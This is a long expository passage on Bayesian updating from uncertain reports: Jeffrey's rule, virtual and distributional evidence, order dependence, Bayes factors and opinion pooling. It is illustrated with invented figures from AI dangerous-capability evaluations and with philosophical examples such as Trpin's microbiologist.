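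Three runs of a test on one AI model are like three tests on one person. The model either has K or lacks it, so the assessor should multiply the likelihoods of the runs if they are independent given whether the model has K. An assessor who reads "it passed 67 percent of its runs" as "there is a 67 percent chance that it passed" has applied a rule for a population of models to a single model.

### Matching the wording to the rule

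Munk and colleagues complain that earlier authors devised examples to suit each rule and seldom said which rule to use in a new case. They propose taking the wording of a statement literally. They would use Jeffrey's rule if the statement gives a distribution for the quantity in question, and virtual evidence if it compares how well the alternatives explain the evidence, for instance by calling one twice as likely as another to explain it. They present these as recommendations, not fundamental truths.

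They recommend another method, distributional evidence, for a statement about how the observable quantity is distributed when the hidden state has a particular value. Tolpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2021. It takes "y has the distribution q" as the observation, and gives it a likelihood for each hidden state x proportional to

exp[Σ q(y) ln p(y | x)].

This is a geometric average of the ordinary likelihoods, weighted by q. Suppose a model passes seven of ten attempts, and the probability of passing each attempt is 0.90 for a model with K and 0.15 for a model without it. The geometric average is about 0.47 with K and 0.25 without, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. The ten separate results, if independent given K, favour K by about 456 to 1. The ratios differ because distributional evidence takes account of the proportions of passes and failures but not the number of attempts. It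 is useful if only a summary of the results survives, such as a set of quantiles, but an assessor who has the counts should use them. The full definition also divides by a constant that can depend on x, and Munk and colleagues showed that omitting it amounts to changing the prior.

### Reports that no joint model could produce

An assessor may also be unable to accept a reported distribution as a final one without contradicting their own model. Munk and colleagues call a reading consistent if one can add the evidence to the model as a further variable, and the enlarged model then yields the reported figures. Virtual evidence is always consistent, because it is by definition an addition of this kind. Jeffrey's rule is consistent only if the reported distributions are what Bayes' theorem would give for some likelihood. With ζ for whatever lies behind a report, there must be a p(ζ | y) such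 that, for every ζ and y,

q(y | ζ) = p(ζ | y) p(y) / p(ζ).

The reports the evaluators might issue, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore average to the assessor's prior. If the prior for K is 0.4, the evaluators could report 0.8 a third of the time and 0.2 the rest of the time. They could not report only 0.8 or 0.5, because any average of those is at least 0.5.

It also follows that the reported distributions cannot on average have a higher variance than the prior, though a single report can leave an assessor less certain than before. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is the probability of "yes" times the probability of "no". A prior of 0.4 has a variance of 0.24, and reports of 0.8 and 0.2 each have a variance of 0.16, so they satisfy the bound. If the prior were 0.9, its variance would be 0.09, and the same two reports would violate the bound.

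Munk and colleagues admit that checking the full condition is usually infeasible. The variance bound can show that a reading is inconsistent, but a reading that satisfies the bound may still be inconsistent. If a reading violates the bound, they suggest revising the model or obtaining better evidence.

### What a misreading costs

The same researchers ran three experiments in which they fixed the correct reading in advance and compared it with the others.

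The simplest example involves an unknown quantity x, a measurement y that scatters around x, and a report that gives y a bell-shaped distribution around 2. Jeffrey's rule is correct here. In one version, the prior for x has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, y scatters around x with a standard deviation of 1, and the report has a standard deviation of 2. Jeffrey's rule gives x a mean of −0.4. Virtual evidence with the same standard deviation gives about −4.7, because it combines the report with a prior that the report already included. Distributional evidence also gives −0.4, but with about half the spread that Jeffrey's rule gives, because in this case it treats 2 as an exact measurement.

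In the other version, the prior had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, y scattered with a standard deviation of 2, and the report's standard deviation was only 0.5. The three answers were indistinguishable. So a misreading does little harm when the report is much more precise than the prior, but it can do a lot of harm when the report is vague and surprising.

In the next experiment, a student drops a ball from 1 metre to estimate the acceleration due to gravity, which is about 9.81 m/s². The stopwatch shows 0.43 seconds, and the student's timing has an error of about 0.025 seconds. The measurement should be treated as virtual evidence, because the error describes how the stopwatch reading varies around the true time. Jeffrey's rule gives a different answer from the virtual evidence method, but both leave the true acceleration plausible. Treating the measurement as distributional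 evidence gives the true acceleration almost no probability, because this method in effect takes 0.43 seconds as exact.

Jeffrey's reading only just satisfies the variance bound. The model gives the falling time a variance of about 0.0007, and the square of the 0.025-second error is about 0.0006. In an earlier version of the paper, Munk and colleagues used an error of 0.03 seconds. Its square, 0.0009, is too large for any joint model to produce if the error is the same for every reading.

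The last experiment simulates seven passes of a planet in front of its star. Astronomers often estimate the times of the passes from the star's brightness, then work out the orbit from those estimates. Jeffrey's rule is correct here because the times are distributions that somebody has already inferred. All three methods agreed on the orbit's shape and angles, but Jeffrey's rule gave a significantly different distribution for its period.

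AI evaluation can have the same two stages. One team estimates capability from transcripts, and another judges risk from that estimate. The second team could misread the estimate, find that most of its conclusions look right, and still be badly wrong about one of them.

### When the alternatives screen off everything else

Even if the 80 percent is a final probability, Jeffrey conditioning may give the wrong answer for D. The assessor knows for certain that the evaluators wrote this sentence, and could condition on that fact instead. Grünwald and Halpern assume that the report is accurate, meaning that K has a probability of 0.80 given that the evaluators issued it. They show that Jeffrey conditioning then matches conditioning on the report exactly when the chance of receiving that report depends only on which alternative is true. Philosophers say that the alternatives screen off everything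 else from the report.

As with the long troubleshooting test, the condition fails if A matters too. Suppose that a model which works well alone impresses the evaluators more, so they would write the sentence for 70 percent of models with both capabilities, 30 percent of those with only K and 10 percent of those without K. The chance of the sentence is 0.21 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.30. Given the sentence, K still has a probability of 0.24/0.30 = 0.8, so the report is accurate, but D has a probability of 0.21/0.30 = 0.7, whereas Jeffrey conditioning would give 0.6.

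Grünwald and Halpern think few realistic situations meet this condition. They show that it can hold if every report the evaluators might have issued concerns the same partition. The condition is harder to defend if the evaluators report on K when K looks likely and on A when A looks unlikely, because their choice of subject then carries information too.

They warn more broadly against using a set of possibilities too coarse to include how the information reached the reader. The prisoner who ignored how the jailer picks names made this mistake.

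Leaving out runs that crashed can be misleading in a similar way. Grünwald and Halpern discuss drug trials from which some patients drop out. Researchers can ignore the missing patients only if the drug affected them in the same way as the others, and in one study the physicians judged that it had affected them very differently. If an AI agent's runs crash mostly on the longest tasks, its pass rate on the completed runs is a poor guide to how well it handles long tasks.

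Diaconis and Zabell proved that Jeffrey updates can arise from conditioning. Building on this proof, Gyenis concludes in *Bayes rules all* (2014) that Jeffrey's rule is best understood as a way to use evidence that is certain but unspecified, like whatever evidence led to the 80 percent verdict.

### What evaluators should write

The categories that Munk and colleagues propose suggest wording that would remove most of the ambiguity. For the invented troubleshooting test, evaluators could write:

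| What they mean | Wording |
|---|---|
| A result | "The model passed. We estimate that a model with K would pass with probability 0.90, and a model without K with probability 0.15." |
| A strength of evidence | "This result is six times as probable if the model has K as if it lacks K." |
| A final probability | "Before the test we gave K a probability of 0.4. Taking account of the test and everything else we know, we now give it 0.8." |
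| The outcome of repeated runs | "We ran the test ten times under the same conditions, and the model passed seven times." |

A result with its likelihoods is the most useful of these, because readers who think 0.15 is too low can substitute their own figure. A final probability needs its starting value beside it. A reader can recover the ratio of 6:1 from 0.4 and 0.8, but not from 0.8 alone. Evaluators should also list the other evidence behind a final probability, so that nobody counts it twice. They should say how many runs they excluded and why, and whether they chose before the test which capabilities to report.

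An assessor who has only the original sentence and can't reach the people who wrote it can calculate D under each interpretation. If they would make the same decision at 0.55 as at 0.60, they don't need to decide whether the sentence reports a 4:1 strength of evidence or a final probability. But if the evaluators could have started from any probability between 0.2 and 0.8, the strength of their test is so uncertain that D could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.69, and the assessor may have to treat the report as too vague to use.

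## When final probabilities are set in turn, order can matter

Suppose one team of evaluators puts the probability of K at 0.8, another puts it at 0.6, and the assessor treats both figures as final probabilities. Jeffrey conditioning on the first figure raises the probability of K from 0.4 to 0.8 and that of D to 0.60. Conditioning on the second then lowers them to 0.6 and 0.45. The assessor would have reached the same numbers if they had ignored the first report, because the probabilities of D given K and given not K never changed. If the reports arrive in the opposite order, K ends at 0.8 and D at 0.60.

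Diaconis and Zabell use a case of this kind as their simplest example of order dependence, in which the later opinion overwrites the earlier one. Overwriting is sensible if the second team knew everything the first team knew, but makes little sense if the teams ran separate tests and each started from 0.4. Both teams then found evidence for K, and if the tests are independent given whether the model has K, together they should raise the probability of K to about 0.9. An assessor who lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 is treating the second team's favourable result as evidence against K.

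### Two reports on linked capabilities

Overwriting is easy to notice when both reports are about K. It is harder to notice when they are about different capabilities, as reports 1 and 2 are. Report 1 puts K at 0.8 and report 2 puts A at 0.3. An assessor who reads report 1 first gets these probabilities:

| | K and A (D) | K only | A only | Neither | Total for K | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
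| Before | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| K set to 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.800 | 0.633 |
| Then A set to 0.3 | 0.284 | 0.382 | 0.016 | 0.318 | 0.666 | 0.300 |

The last step multiplies both cells in which A is true by 0.3/0.633, or about 0.47, and both cells in which A is false by 0.7/0.367, or about 1.91. This gives A the required probability of 0.3, but it also lowers the probability of K from 0.8 to about 0.67, although report 2 contained no test of troubleshooting.

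A colleague who reads report 2 first gets these:

| | K and A (D) | K only | A only | Neither | Total for K | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| A set to 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.117 | 0.075 | 0.583 | 0.342 | 0.300 |
| Then K set to 0.8 | 0.527 | 0.273 | 0.023 | 0.177 | 0.800 | 0.550 |

This time K stays at 0.8, but A has gone from 0.3 to 0.55. The two readers started with the same table and read the same two reports, but one gives D a probability of 0.28 and the colleague gives it 0.53. If their organisation restricts any model for which the probability of D is above 0.5, only the colleague's estimate would lead it to restrict this one.

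Both readers calculated correctly. Each update sets the probability given in its own report, and the second update changes the probability that the first had set. Requiring K to be 0.8 and A to be 0.3 at the same time is a different calculation with a different answer. Each step also requires a separate judgement that rigidity holds. When the first reader sets A to 0.3, they assume that report 2 does not change the probability of K given A, which report 1 had already raised from 0.75 to about 0.95. Diaconis and Zabell describe this as a psychological condition that one has to check or accept at every stage, and they say mathematics cannot help with this.

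### When two updates commute

Mathematics can, however, identify which pairs of updates commute. Write K₁ for K and K₂ for not K, and A₁ and A₂ likewise. Let the reports require new probabilities kᵢ for the first partition and aⱼ for the second. Setting the K probabilities first and the A probabilities second gives each cell the final probability

r(Kᵢ and Aⱼ) = p(Kᵢ and Aⱼ) × kᵢ/p(Kᵢ) × aⱼ/q(Aⱼ),

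where q(Aⱼ) = Σᵢ p(Aⱼ | Kᵢ) kᵢ is the probability that Aⱼ has after the first update. The opposite order gives

r′(Kᵢ and Aⱼ) = p(Kᵢ and Aⱼ) × aⱼ/p(Aⱼ) × kᵢ/q′(Kᵢ),

where q′(Kᵢ) = Σⱼ p(Kᵢ | Aⱼ) aⱼ. The formulas differ only in their denominators. In each order, the first update divides by an original probability and the second divides by one that the first has already changed. Dividing the second formula by the first removes everything else:

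r′/r = [p(Kᵢ)/q′(Kᵢ)] × [q(Aⱼ)/p(Aⱼ)]

For D this is (0.4/0.342) × (0.633/0.4), or about 1.85, which is the factor between 0.284 and 0.527.

The updates commute if this ratio is 1 in every cell, so that p(Kᵢ) q(Aⱼ) = q′(Kᵢ) p(Aⱼ) for every i and j. Summing both sides over j gives p(Kᵢ) = q′(Kᵢ), and summing over i gives q(Aⱼ) = p(Aⱼ). So the updates commute exactly when setting the K probabilities leaves the A probabilities unchanged, and vice versa. Diaconis and Zabell proved this and named the condition Jeffrey independence.

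The proof requires every combination of a cell from one partition and a cell from the other to have a probability above zero. It therefore doesn't cover two reports about the same partition, where combinations such as "K and not K" are impossible. If both reports put K at 0.8, they give the same result in either order, even though each changes the probabilities of the other's partition.

Diaconis and Zabell also showed that if both reported probabilities still hold at the end of each order, the two orders agree on everything else. An assessor can use this as a check. When the first reader finishes and sees that K has fallen from 0.8 to 0.67, they can tell, without working through the other order, that it would have given a different answer.

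Ordinary statistical independence is enough to guarantee Jeffrey independence. Suppose the assessor had thought K and A unrelated, with the same totals of 0.4 each:

| | K and A (D) | K only | A only | Neither | Total for K | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| K set to 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Then A set to 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
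| *Other order:* A set to 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Then K set to 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Diaconis and Zabell give an example in which order doesn't matter. A theft has four equally likely suspects. Two are left-handed, two are women, and exactly one is both. One piece of evidence puts the probability that the thief is left-handed at 0.8, and another puts the probability that the thief is a woman at 0.7. Because handedness and sex are unrelated among the suspects, each suspect's final probability is the same whichever piece of evidence comes first. For the left-handed woman, it is 0.56.

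If the two partitions are related, the updates can commute only for particular new probabilities. When two yes-or-no questions, such as K and A, are related at all, changing the probability of one always changes the probability of the other, so the updates commute only if both reports leave the assessor's probabilities unchanged. If both partitions have three or more alternatives, the changes can cancel out, and Diaconis and Zabell construct a case in which they do.

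This is a problem for assessments of dangerous capabilities, because an assessor who expects models to be strong or weak across the board will have a table in which the capabilities are linked. The size of the problem depends on the strength of the link. If K and A each start at 0.4 and D starts at 0.20, the two orders leave D at 0.26 and 0.31, which is a tolerable difference for many purposes. The difference is too large for those purposes when D starts at 0.30, because the two orders then leave it at 0.28 and 0.53.

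Whether order changes the probability of D also depends on what the reports claim. If each report had raised the probability of its capability to 0.8, D would have been 0.76 in either order, because the starting table treats K and A symmetrically. The updates still would not have commuted, since K would have ended at 0.87 in one order and 0.80 in the other. So two assessors who apply the reports in different orders may agree about the danger but disagree about the capabilities behind it, and a third report could then lead them to disagree about the danger too.

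### Is order dependence a defect?

Many people find this behaviour unacceptable in a rule for learning from evidence. Koundouri, Pittis and Samartzis (2025), in *Uncertain Evidence and the Order of Updates*, call it a key problem with Jeffrey conditioning. They write for econometricians and worry that two people with identical priors and the same total evidence can reach different conclusions just because they processed the evidence in a different order.

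The complaint rests on the principle that the order in which someone acquires evidence should not affect what it is reasonable for them to believe. In *The Commutativity of Evidence*, Gardiner uses this principle to argue against the popular view that someone who disagrees with an equally competent colleague should move towards the colleague's opinion. Suppose someone assigns a claim a probability of 0.4, averages it with one colleague's 0.8, and then averages the result with another colleague's 0.6. They move to 0.6 and stay there. If they meet the colleagues in the opposite order, they move to 0.5 and then to 0.65.

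Giving each report only half weight does not remove the problem. In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) study people who read two newspaper columns about different election candidates. These readers revise their opinion of each candidate in light of the columnist's, and use Jeffrey conditioning to adjust everything else. The paper shows that if they split the difference with each columnist, the order in which they read the columns can still affect their final opinions. In the running example, an assessor who moves halfway towards each report's figure ends with D at 0.36 if they read report 1 first and 0.41 if they read report 2 first. This gap is smaller than before but no better justified.

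Pettigrew and Weisberg allow that order should sometimes matter. Their example is a pundit who gives a serious opinion if consulted first but, if consulted second, is so insulted that they lose their temper and say something wild. The evidence itself therefore depends on the order. Liu, Sekatski and Scarani (2026), in *Quantum Belief Characterization*, mention a measurement that irreversibly alters the molecule it measures, so nobody can take a second reading of the original state. An AI evaluation could have a similar problem if developers retrain the model between two tests, because the later result would then be about a different model. But when an assessor reads two finished reports, the reading order does not change the evidence in them.

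The main reply to the critics is that they have misidentified the evidence. Wagner finds two ideas in their complaint. The first, which Wagner considers uncontroversial, is that two people who learn the same things in different orders should end with the same probabilities. The second, which Wagner calls "profoundly mistaken", is that two people have learned the same thing if they have the same new probabilities for a partition. The reason it is mistaken, which Carnap had already seen in his correspondence with Jeffrey in the 1950s, is that a new probability depends on what the person believed before as well as on what they have just learned. This is also true of the evaluators' 80 percent.

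Glancing at a jellybean in poor light shows how this works. A viewer starts with a probability of 0.1 that it is red. A first glance raises this to 0.8, and a second, less informative glance raises it to 0.9. Now reverse the numbers, so that the viewer goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and then to 0.8. The second step lowers the probability of red. Neither of the original glances was evidence against red, so this viewer can't have had the same two glances in the opposite order. If they really had, the weaker glance might have moved them from 0.1 only to about 0.2, and the stronger one would then have taken them to 0.9. (These are the figures one gets by assuming that each glance changes the odds by the same factor as before.)

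Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, used this point to defend Jeffrey's rule. Reversing the order of the probabilities does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them, so in the critics' cases the different conclusions do not come from the same experiences in a different order. Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation of why the rule fails to commute.

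Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, objects that Lange's defence concedes too much. The input to Bayesian conditioning is a fact that stays the same whatever one believed beforehand. If Lange is right, the inputs to Jeffrey's rule depend on one's prior beliefs. Cassell argues that the rule is then defective, because it either fails to commute its own inputs or commutes things of the wrong kind.

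The objection is much stronger in some settings than in others.

A viewer of the jellybean who has the weaker glance first can settle on 0.2, and the rule then causes no problem, though it doesn't supply that number. Lange's defence depends on adjusting the numbers to suit the order. Someone who reads other people's reports has only the numbers, with no glance of their own to guide the adjustment, so Cassell's complaint about the inputs is serious for them.

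In the running example, the evaluators behind report 2 moved the probability of A from 0.4 to 0.3, which cuts the odds on A by about a third. The reader who has already seen report 1 moves it from 0.63 to 0.3, which cuts the odds by about three-quarters. The colleague, who reads the reports in the other order, moves the probability of K from 0.34 to 0.8. This multiplies the odds on K by 7.7, whereas the evaluators' evidence multiplied them by 6. Each reader has overstated the effect of the report they read last. Recording the change in odds instead of the final probability avoids this error, and the order of the reports then no longer matters.

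One of the two answers can be right if one group of evaluators knew the other's results. If the evaluators behind report 2 had read report 1 and still put A at 0.3, then 0.3 takes both reports into account, and D should be 0.28, provided that rigidity holds. If the evaluators behind report 1 had read report 2, D should be 0.53 by the same reasoning. The assessor cannot tell which group had read the other's report from the order in which he or she happens to open them.

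### Forty looks at the wrong conclusion

Final probabilities can also mislead when order doesn't matter. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, imagines a microbiologist, Freya, who knows that a sample contains one of two strains of bacteria. One strain shows a trait in 75 percent of the parts she might inspect, and the other shows it in every part. She considers the strains equally likely, but the sample contains the second. Freya inspects 40 different parts with a poor instrument, and each inspection leaves her 70 percent sure that she saw the trait.

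She was more confident of the truth than of the alternative on every look. Yet if she uses Jeffrey's rule each time, she ends up about 99 percent sure of the wrong strain. The first look shows why. Before it, her probability of seeing the trait was the average of 0.75 and 1, or 0.875. Setting it to 0.7 is therefore a reduction. The remaining 0.3 goes to the trait's being absent, which is possible only with the first strain. The new probability of that strain is

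0.7 × (0.375/0.875) + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6,

and it keeps rising, to 0.89 after ten looks and 0.96 after twenty. A strong prior doesn't protect her. If she starts 99 percent sure of the correct strain, two looks bring her down to 53 percent.

Greater confidence in each look helps Freya only gradually. Trpin proved that if her confidence stays at a constant level between 0.75 and 1, her probability for the correct strain settles at a value that depends on where that level falls in the range, whatever her prior. At a constant 0.9, it approaches only 0.6. She can also go wrong when her confidence varies. In a version with five possible strains, her confidence alternates between 0.9 and 0.6, and after 250 looks she is again about 99 percent sure of a strain that shows the trait 75 percent of the time, though the real one always shows it.

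Rigidity holds throughout, because the strain affects what Freya sees only through the presence or absence of the trait. Earlier philosophers had defended Jeffrey's rule by proving that, when rigidity holds, someone who follows it cannot be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose money, while someone who departs from it can. Trpin accepts the proofs but thinks this protection is not enough if the rule can foreseeably make a person nearly certain of something false. He thinks the rule favours whichever hypothesis best predicts the person's level of confidence, when it should favour the one that best predicts what is there.

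One could reply that Freya's evidence really was misleading, since each look lowered her confidence in something true. Trpin answers that this definition makes the quality of the evidence depend on what she already believed. He is more sympathetic to the reply that people with different priors shouldn't all assign the same probability after the same experience. Suppose one person is 99.9 percent sure that a die has only red faces, and another is equally sure that it has only blue ones. Both look at a photograph of a throw that is too murky to favour either colour. If each sets the probability of red to 0.5, Jeffrey's rule moves them both to 50 percent because of a worthless photograph. They would do better to ignore it. But Trpin worries that the rule would become too flexible if people could decline to apply it whenever they disliked the result.

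Pearl's rule can make the second reply precise. Suppose that Freya's 70 percent describes the strength of each look, so that what she saw is 7/3 times as probable if the trait is present as if it is absent. The relative probability of what she saw is then 0.7 under the correct strain and 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 under the other, so each look favours the correct strain by 7 to 6. Forty looks multiply the odds by about 476, leaving Freya 99.8 percent sure of the correct strain. The murky photograph has a ratio of 1 to 1, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Trpin's example is therefore a strong argument against treating a series of first impressions as final probabilities, but a weaker one against using Jeffrey's rule when somebody has already taken their prior into account.

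Graders of AI evaluations could easily produce Freya's problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with some capability completes every task in a set and a model without it completes 75 percent of them. An automated grader reads 40 transcripts, all of them successes, and marks each one as "70 percent likely to be a success". An assessor who starts from even odds and applies Jeffrey's rule to those marks one at a time would become 99 percent sure that the model lacks the capability.

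## Recording the change in odds, so that order drops out

The evaluators behind report 1 moved the odds on K from 2:3 to 4:1, and those behind report 2 moved the odds on A from 2:3 to 3:7. Dividing the new odds by the old ones gives the Bayes factor, which is 6 for K and 9/14, or about 0.64, for A. A factor above 1 raises the odds that the capability is present, a factor below 1 lowers them, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged. Wagner has pointed out that codebreakers at Bletchley Park, including Alan Turing and I. J. Good, used the logarithm of the Bayes factor to record how strongly a finding favoured one hypothesis over another.

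In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed using a number of this kind, in place of a final probability, as the input to Jeffrey conditioning. Pettigrew and Weisberg set out the method in two steps. With β for the factor and E for the statement that the evidence bears on, one first calculates

q(E) = β p(E) / [β p(E) + p(not E)]

and then adjusts every other probability by Jeffrey conditioning on "E" and "not E". Jeffrey's formula stays the same, and so does the assumption of rigidity. But the new probability of E now depends on the old one, so the same β takes two readers to different probabilities if they start from different ones.

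### The two reports again

Here are both orders, with each report recorded as a factor:

| | K and A (D) | K only | A only | Neither | Total for K | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Odds on K times 6 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.167 | 0.800 | 0.633 |
| Then odds on A times 9/14 | 0.498 | 0.258 | 0.028 | 0.215 | 0.757 | 0.526 |
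| *Other order:* odds on A times 9/14 | 0.225 | 0.117 | 0.075 | 0.583 | 0.342 | 0.300 |
| Then odds on K times 6 | 0.498 | 0.258 | 0.028 | 0.215 | 0.757 | 0.526 |

D ends at 0.50 in either order, whereas setting final probabilities gave 0.28 in one order and 0.53 in the other. The order doesn't matter here because each report multiplies cells by a fixed number, and the product is the same in any order. If we leave the rescaling until the end, report 1 multiplies both cells in which K is true by 6, and report 2 multiplies both cells in which A is true by 9/14. The four cells become 1.157, 0.600, 0.064 and 0.500, and dividing each by their sum, 2.321, gives the last row of the table.

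An assessor with the underlying results would reach the same figures by Bayesian conditioning. The likelihood ratio for the troubleshooting test was 0.90 to 0.15, or 6. Suppose the result on long tasks has probability 0.45 if the model has A and 0.70 if it lacks A, a ratio of 9/14. If the two results are independent given which cell is true, conditioning on both gives D a probability of 0.1215/0.24375, which is again 0.498. *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, by Stewart and Ojea Quintana, shows algebraically that when a revision comes from conditioning on a result, the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio. Pearl's rule uses the same arithmetic.

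Neither capability's final probability matches the figure in its own report. K ends at 0.76 instead of 0.8 because the model is probably strong or weak all round, so a poor result on long tasks is mild evidence against expertise. A ends at 0.53, well above the 0.3 in report 2, because the evaluators who wrote 0.3 had not taken the troubleshooting result into account.

The two orders give the same value for D, but that doesn't make the value precise. An organisation that restricts models when D is above 0.5 would leave this one unrestricted at 0.498. If the factor for K were 6.1 instead of 6, D would be just above 0.5, and nobody knows the strength of a real test accurately enough to tell those two factors apart.

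### When equal factors are required

Field showed that two updates commute if each has the same factors in either order. *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (Wagner, 2002) treats equal Bayes factors, rather than equal final probabilities, as the sign that two people have learned the same thing.

Wagner's theorem covers partitions with any number of alternatives. Suppose one reader updates on partition E and then on partition F, while a colleague starts with the same probabilities and updates on F and then on E. If the Bayes factor between every two alternatives in E is the same for both readers, and likewise for F, they end with the same probabilities. The converse holds under Wagner's regularity condition, which requires that for any two alternatives in one partition, some alternative in the other has a positive probability of occurring with each of them. The table for K and A meets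 this condition because none of its four cells is zero.

For two capabilities, the proof uses the two cells in which A is true. Updating on A multiplies both by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same. Only the update on K changes that ratio, multiplying it by the Bayes factor for K. The ratio starts at 0.30 to 0.10, or 3, and a factor of 6 raises it to 18. If both orders lead to the same final table, this ratio must be the same in both, and so must the factor. When the two readers set final probabilities, the ratio ended at 18 for one and at about 23 for the colleague, who had in effect used a factor of 7.7 for K. Their final tables therefore could not have matched, whatever the other numbers in the table were.

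Two reports about the same capability do not meet the condition. If both set K to 0.8, the updates commute, but whichever report the assessor reads first has a factor of 6 and the other has a factor of 1.

With three or more alternatives, evaluators need a factor for each alternative relative to a common baseline. Suppose they class a model's troubleshooting knowledge as weak, moderate or expert, and a test changes the three probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Relative to "weak", the factor for "moderate" is (0.4/0.2)/(0.3/0.5), or about 3.3, and the factor for "expert" is 5. Wagner credits this form of Jeffrey's rule to Jeffrey and his co-author Michael Hendrickson.

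### Why not divide the probabilities?

Recording each new probability divided by the old one would be simpler. For report 1, these ratios are 2 for K and 1/3 for not K. Jeffrey proposed using such ratios in a 1988 paper to simplify Field's method. Wagner wrote the *Postscript* to correct the error.

A ratio of probabilities only makes sense for some starting points. Evidence that doubles a probability of 0.4 cannot double a probability of 0.6, because the result would exceed 1. Even when neither result exceeds 1, the two can fail to sum to 1. A colleague who has already read report 2 gives K a probability of 0.342 and not K a probability of 0.658. Doubling the first and dividing the second by three gives 0.683 and 0.219, which sum to 0.90. In the example from Jeffrey's paper, the cells at the intermediate step sum to 441/437, which is close enough to 1 that the discrepancy would be easy to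 mistake for rounding.

When Jeffrey learned of the problem, he suggested rescaling the cells so that they sum to 1. This works, but it makes the ratios in the two orders proportional rather than equal. Rescaling multiplies the ratios for two cells by the same number, so it preserves their quotient, which is the Bayes factor (2 divided by 1/3, or 6). Recording the difference between the new and old probabilities can fail in a similar way, because adding 0.4 to a probability of 0.7 gives 1.1.

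### One benchmark in three reports

Field thought of the factor as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. In 1980 the philosopher Daniel Garber objected that one could then become nearly certain just by continuing to look at something in poor light, if each glance is the same stimulus and has the same factor above 1. With a factor of 6, three glances would raise the probability of K from 0.40 to 0.80, then to 0.96, then to 0.99, whereas setting it to 0.80 three times would leave it at 0.80.

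Readers of evaluations can easily make this mistake. Suppose a developer publishes the result of the troubleshooting test in its system card, a government institute quotes it in its own assessment of the model, and a website that aggregates benchmark scores lists it too. The assessor now has three documents that each report a pass with a factor of 6, but all three describe the same test. Multiplying by 6 three times would make the assessor 99 percent sure of K on the evidence of one test. Recording final probabilities instead would avoid counting a repeated test again, but it would also discard the evidence from a separate test.

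Wagner replied to Garber that we learn nothing new from further glances, so every factor after the first is 1. This seems right, and it means treating the factor as a measure of what someone has learned and not of what is in front of them. It also leaves the assessor with a job that the arithmetic cannot do, which is to decide how much of a report is new. For a second report, the factor should be

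p(report 2 | K and report 1) / p(report 2 | not K and report 1).

The institute would have quoted the developer's pass whether or not the model has K, so the ratio is 1. If the institute wrote new questions and ran its own test, the ratio might be close to 6. If it reran the developer's questions, the ratio would be somewhere in between, depending on how a model without K might have passed. A rerun is a useful check if the model passed by luck, but it adds almost nothing if the model had seen the answers in training, because it would pass again. Estimating the ratio when tests partly overlap like this requires a model of how their errors are correlated.

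Order can also matter again when organisations reuse one another's published figures. Suppose four organisations publish in turn, each after running one new test, and each multiplies its own factor by every figure already published, wrongly assuming that these figures rest on separate evidence. The second organisation's figure correctly covers two tests. The third organisation counts the first test twice, because the second's figure already includes it. The fourth counts the first test four times, the second test twice, and the other two once each. A reader who sees only the fourth figure gets an answer that depends heavily on who published first, even though every organisation used Bayes factors.

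### Different readers, different factors

Two people can reasonably get different factors from the same observation. *Why Bayesian Psychology Is Incomplete* (Döring 1999) describes two people who glimpse a shirt under a neon light, and it looks the same bluish-green to both. One had been nearly sure that it was blue and is now less sure. The other had thought blue unlikely and now thinks it more likely. If the first goes from 0.9 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.4 (invented numbers), their factors are 1/6 and 6, so by this measure the same glimpse was evidence against blue for the first person and for blue for the second.

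This can make sense if they had different alternatives in mind. A greenish look is evidence against blue if someone thinks the shirt must be either blue or green, but it is evidence for blue if they think the shirt must be either blue or red.

"Lacks K" is also a mixed category, which includes both models that know almost nothing about laboratory work and models that fall just short of an expert. Suppose that experts pass the troubleshooting test with probability 0.90, near-experts with probability 0.50 and novices with probability 0.05. If two in nine models without K are near-experts, the average for models without K is 0.15 and the factor is 6. A reader who thinks that a model without K is almost certainly a novice should use a factor of about 18, and one who thinks it is almost certainly a near-expert should use about 1.8. A second pass on a similar test would multiply the odds by only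 about 2.3, even if the tests were independent for a model at any given level, because the first pass makes it more likely that a model without K is a near-expert.

Evaluators can avoid most of this trouble by publishing the three probabilities instead of the single factor. Readers can then apply their own view of the mix, and the order of the evidence still makes no difference. A reader may also need a different factor because of their background beliefs about the test itself.

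### Combining verdicts from several assessors

Often an assessor has no factors to work with, only other people's probabilities. Pettigrew and Weisberg's newspaper reader is 40 percent confident that a candidate will win and then reads a column that puts the chance at 80 percent. If the reader and the columnist are equally competent and well informed, what should the reader now think? Averaging gives 0.60. Pettigrew and Weisberg favour multiplicative pooling. With P for the reader's probabilities and Q for the columnist's, the pooled probability is

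P(E) Q(E) / [P(E) Q(E) + P(not E) Q(not E)],

which is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73. This is Field's rule under another description. The columnist's odds of 4:1 serve as the factor, just as they did for the assessor who took "80% confident" as a strength of evidence and also arrived at 0.73. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, named the rule "upco", an abbreviation of their title.

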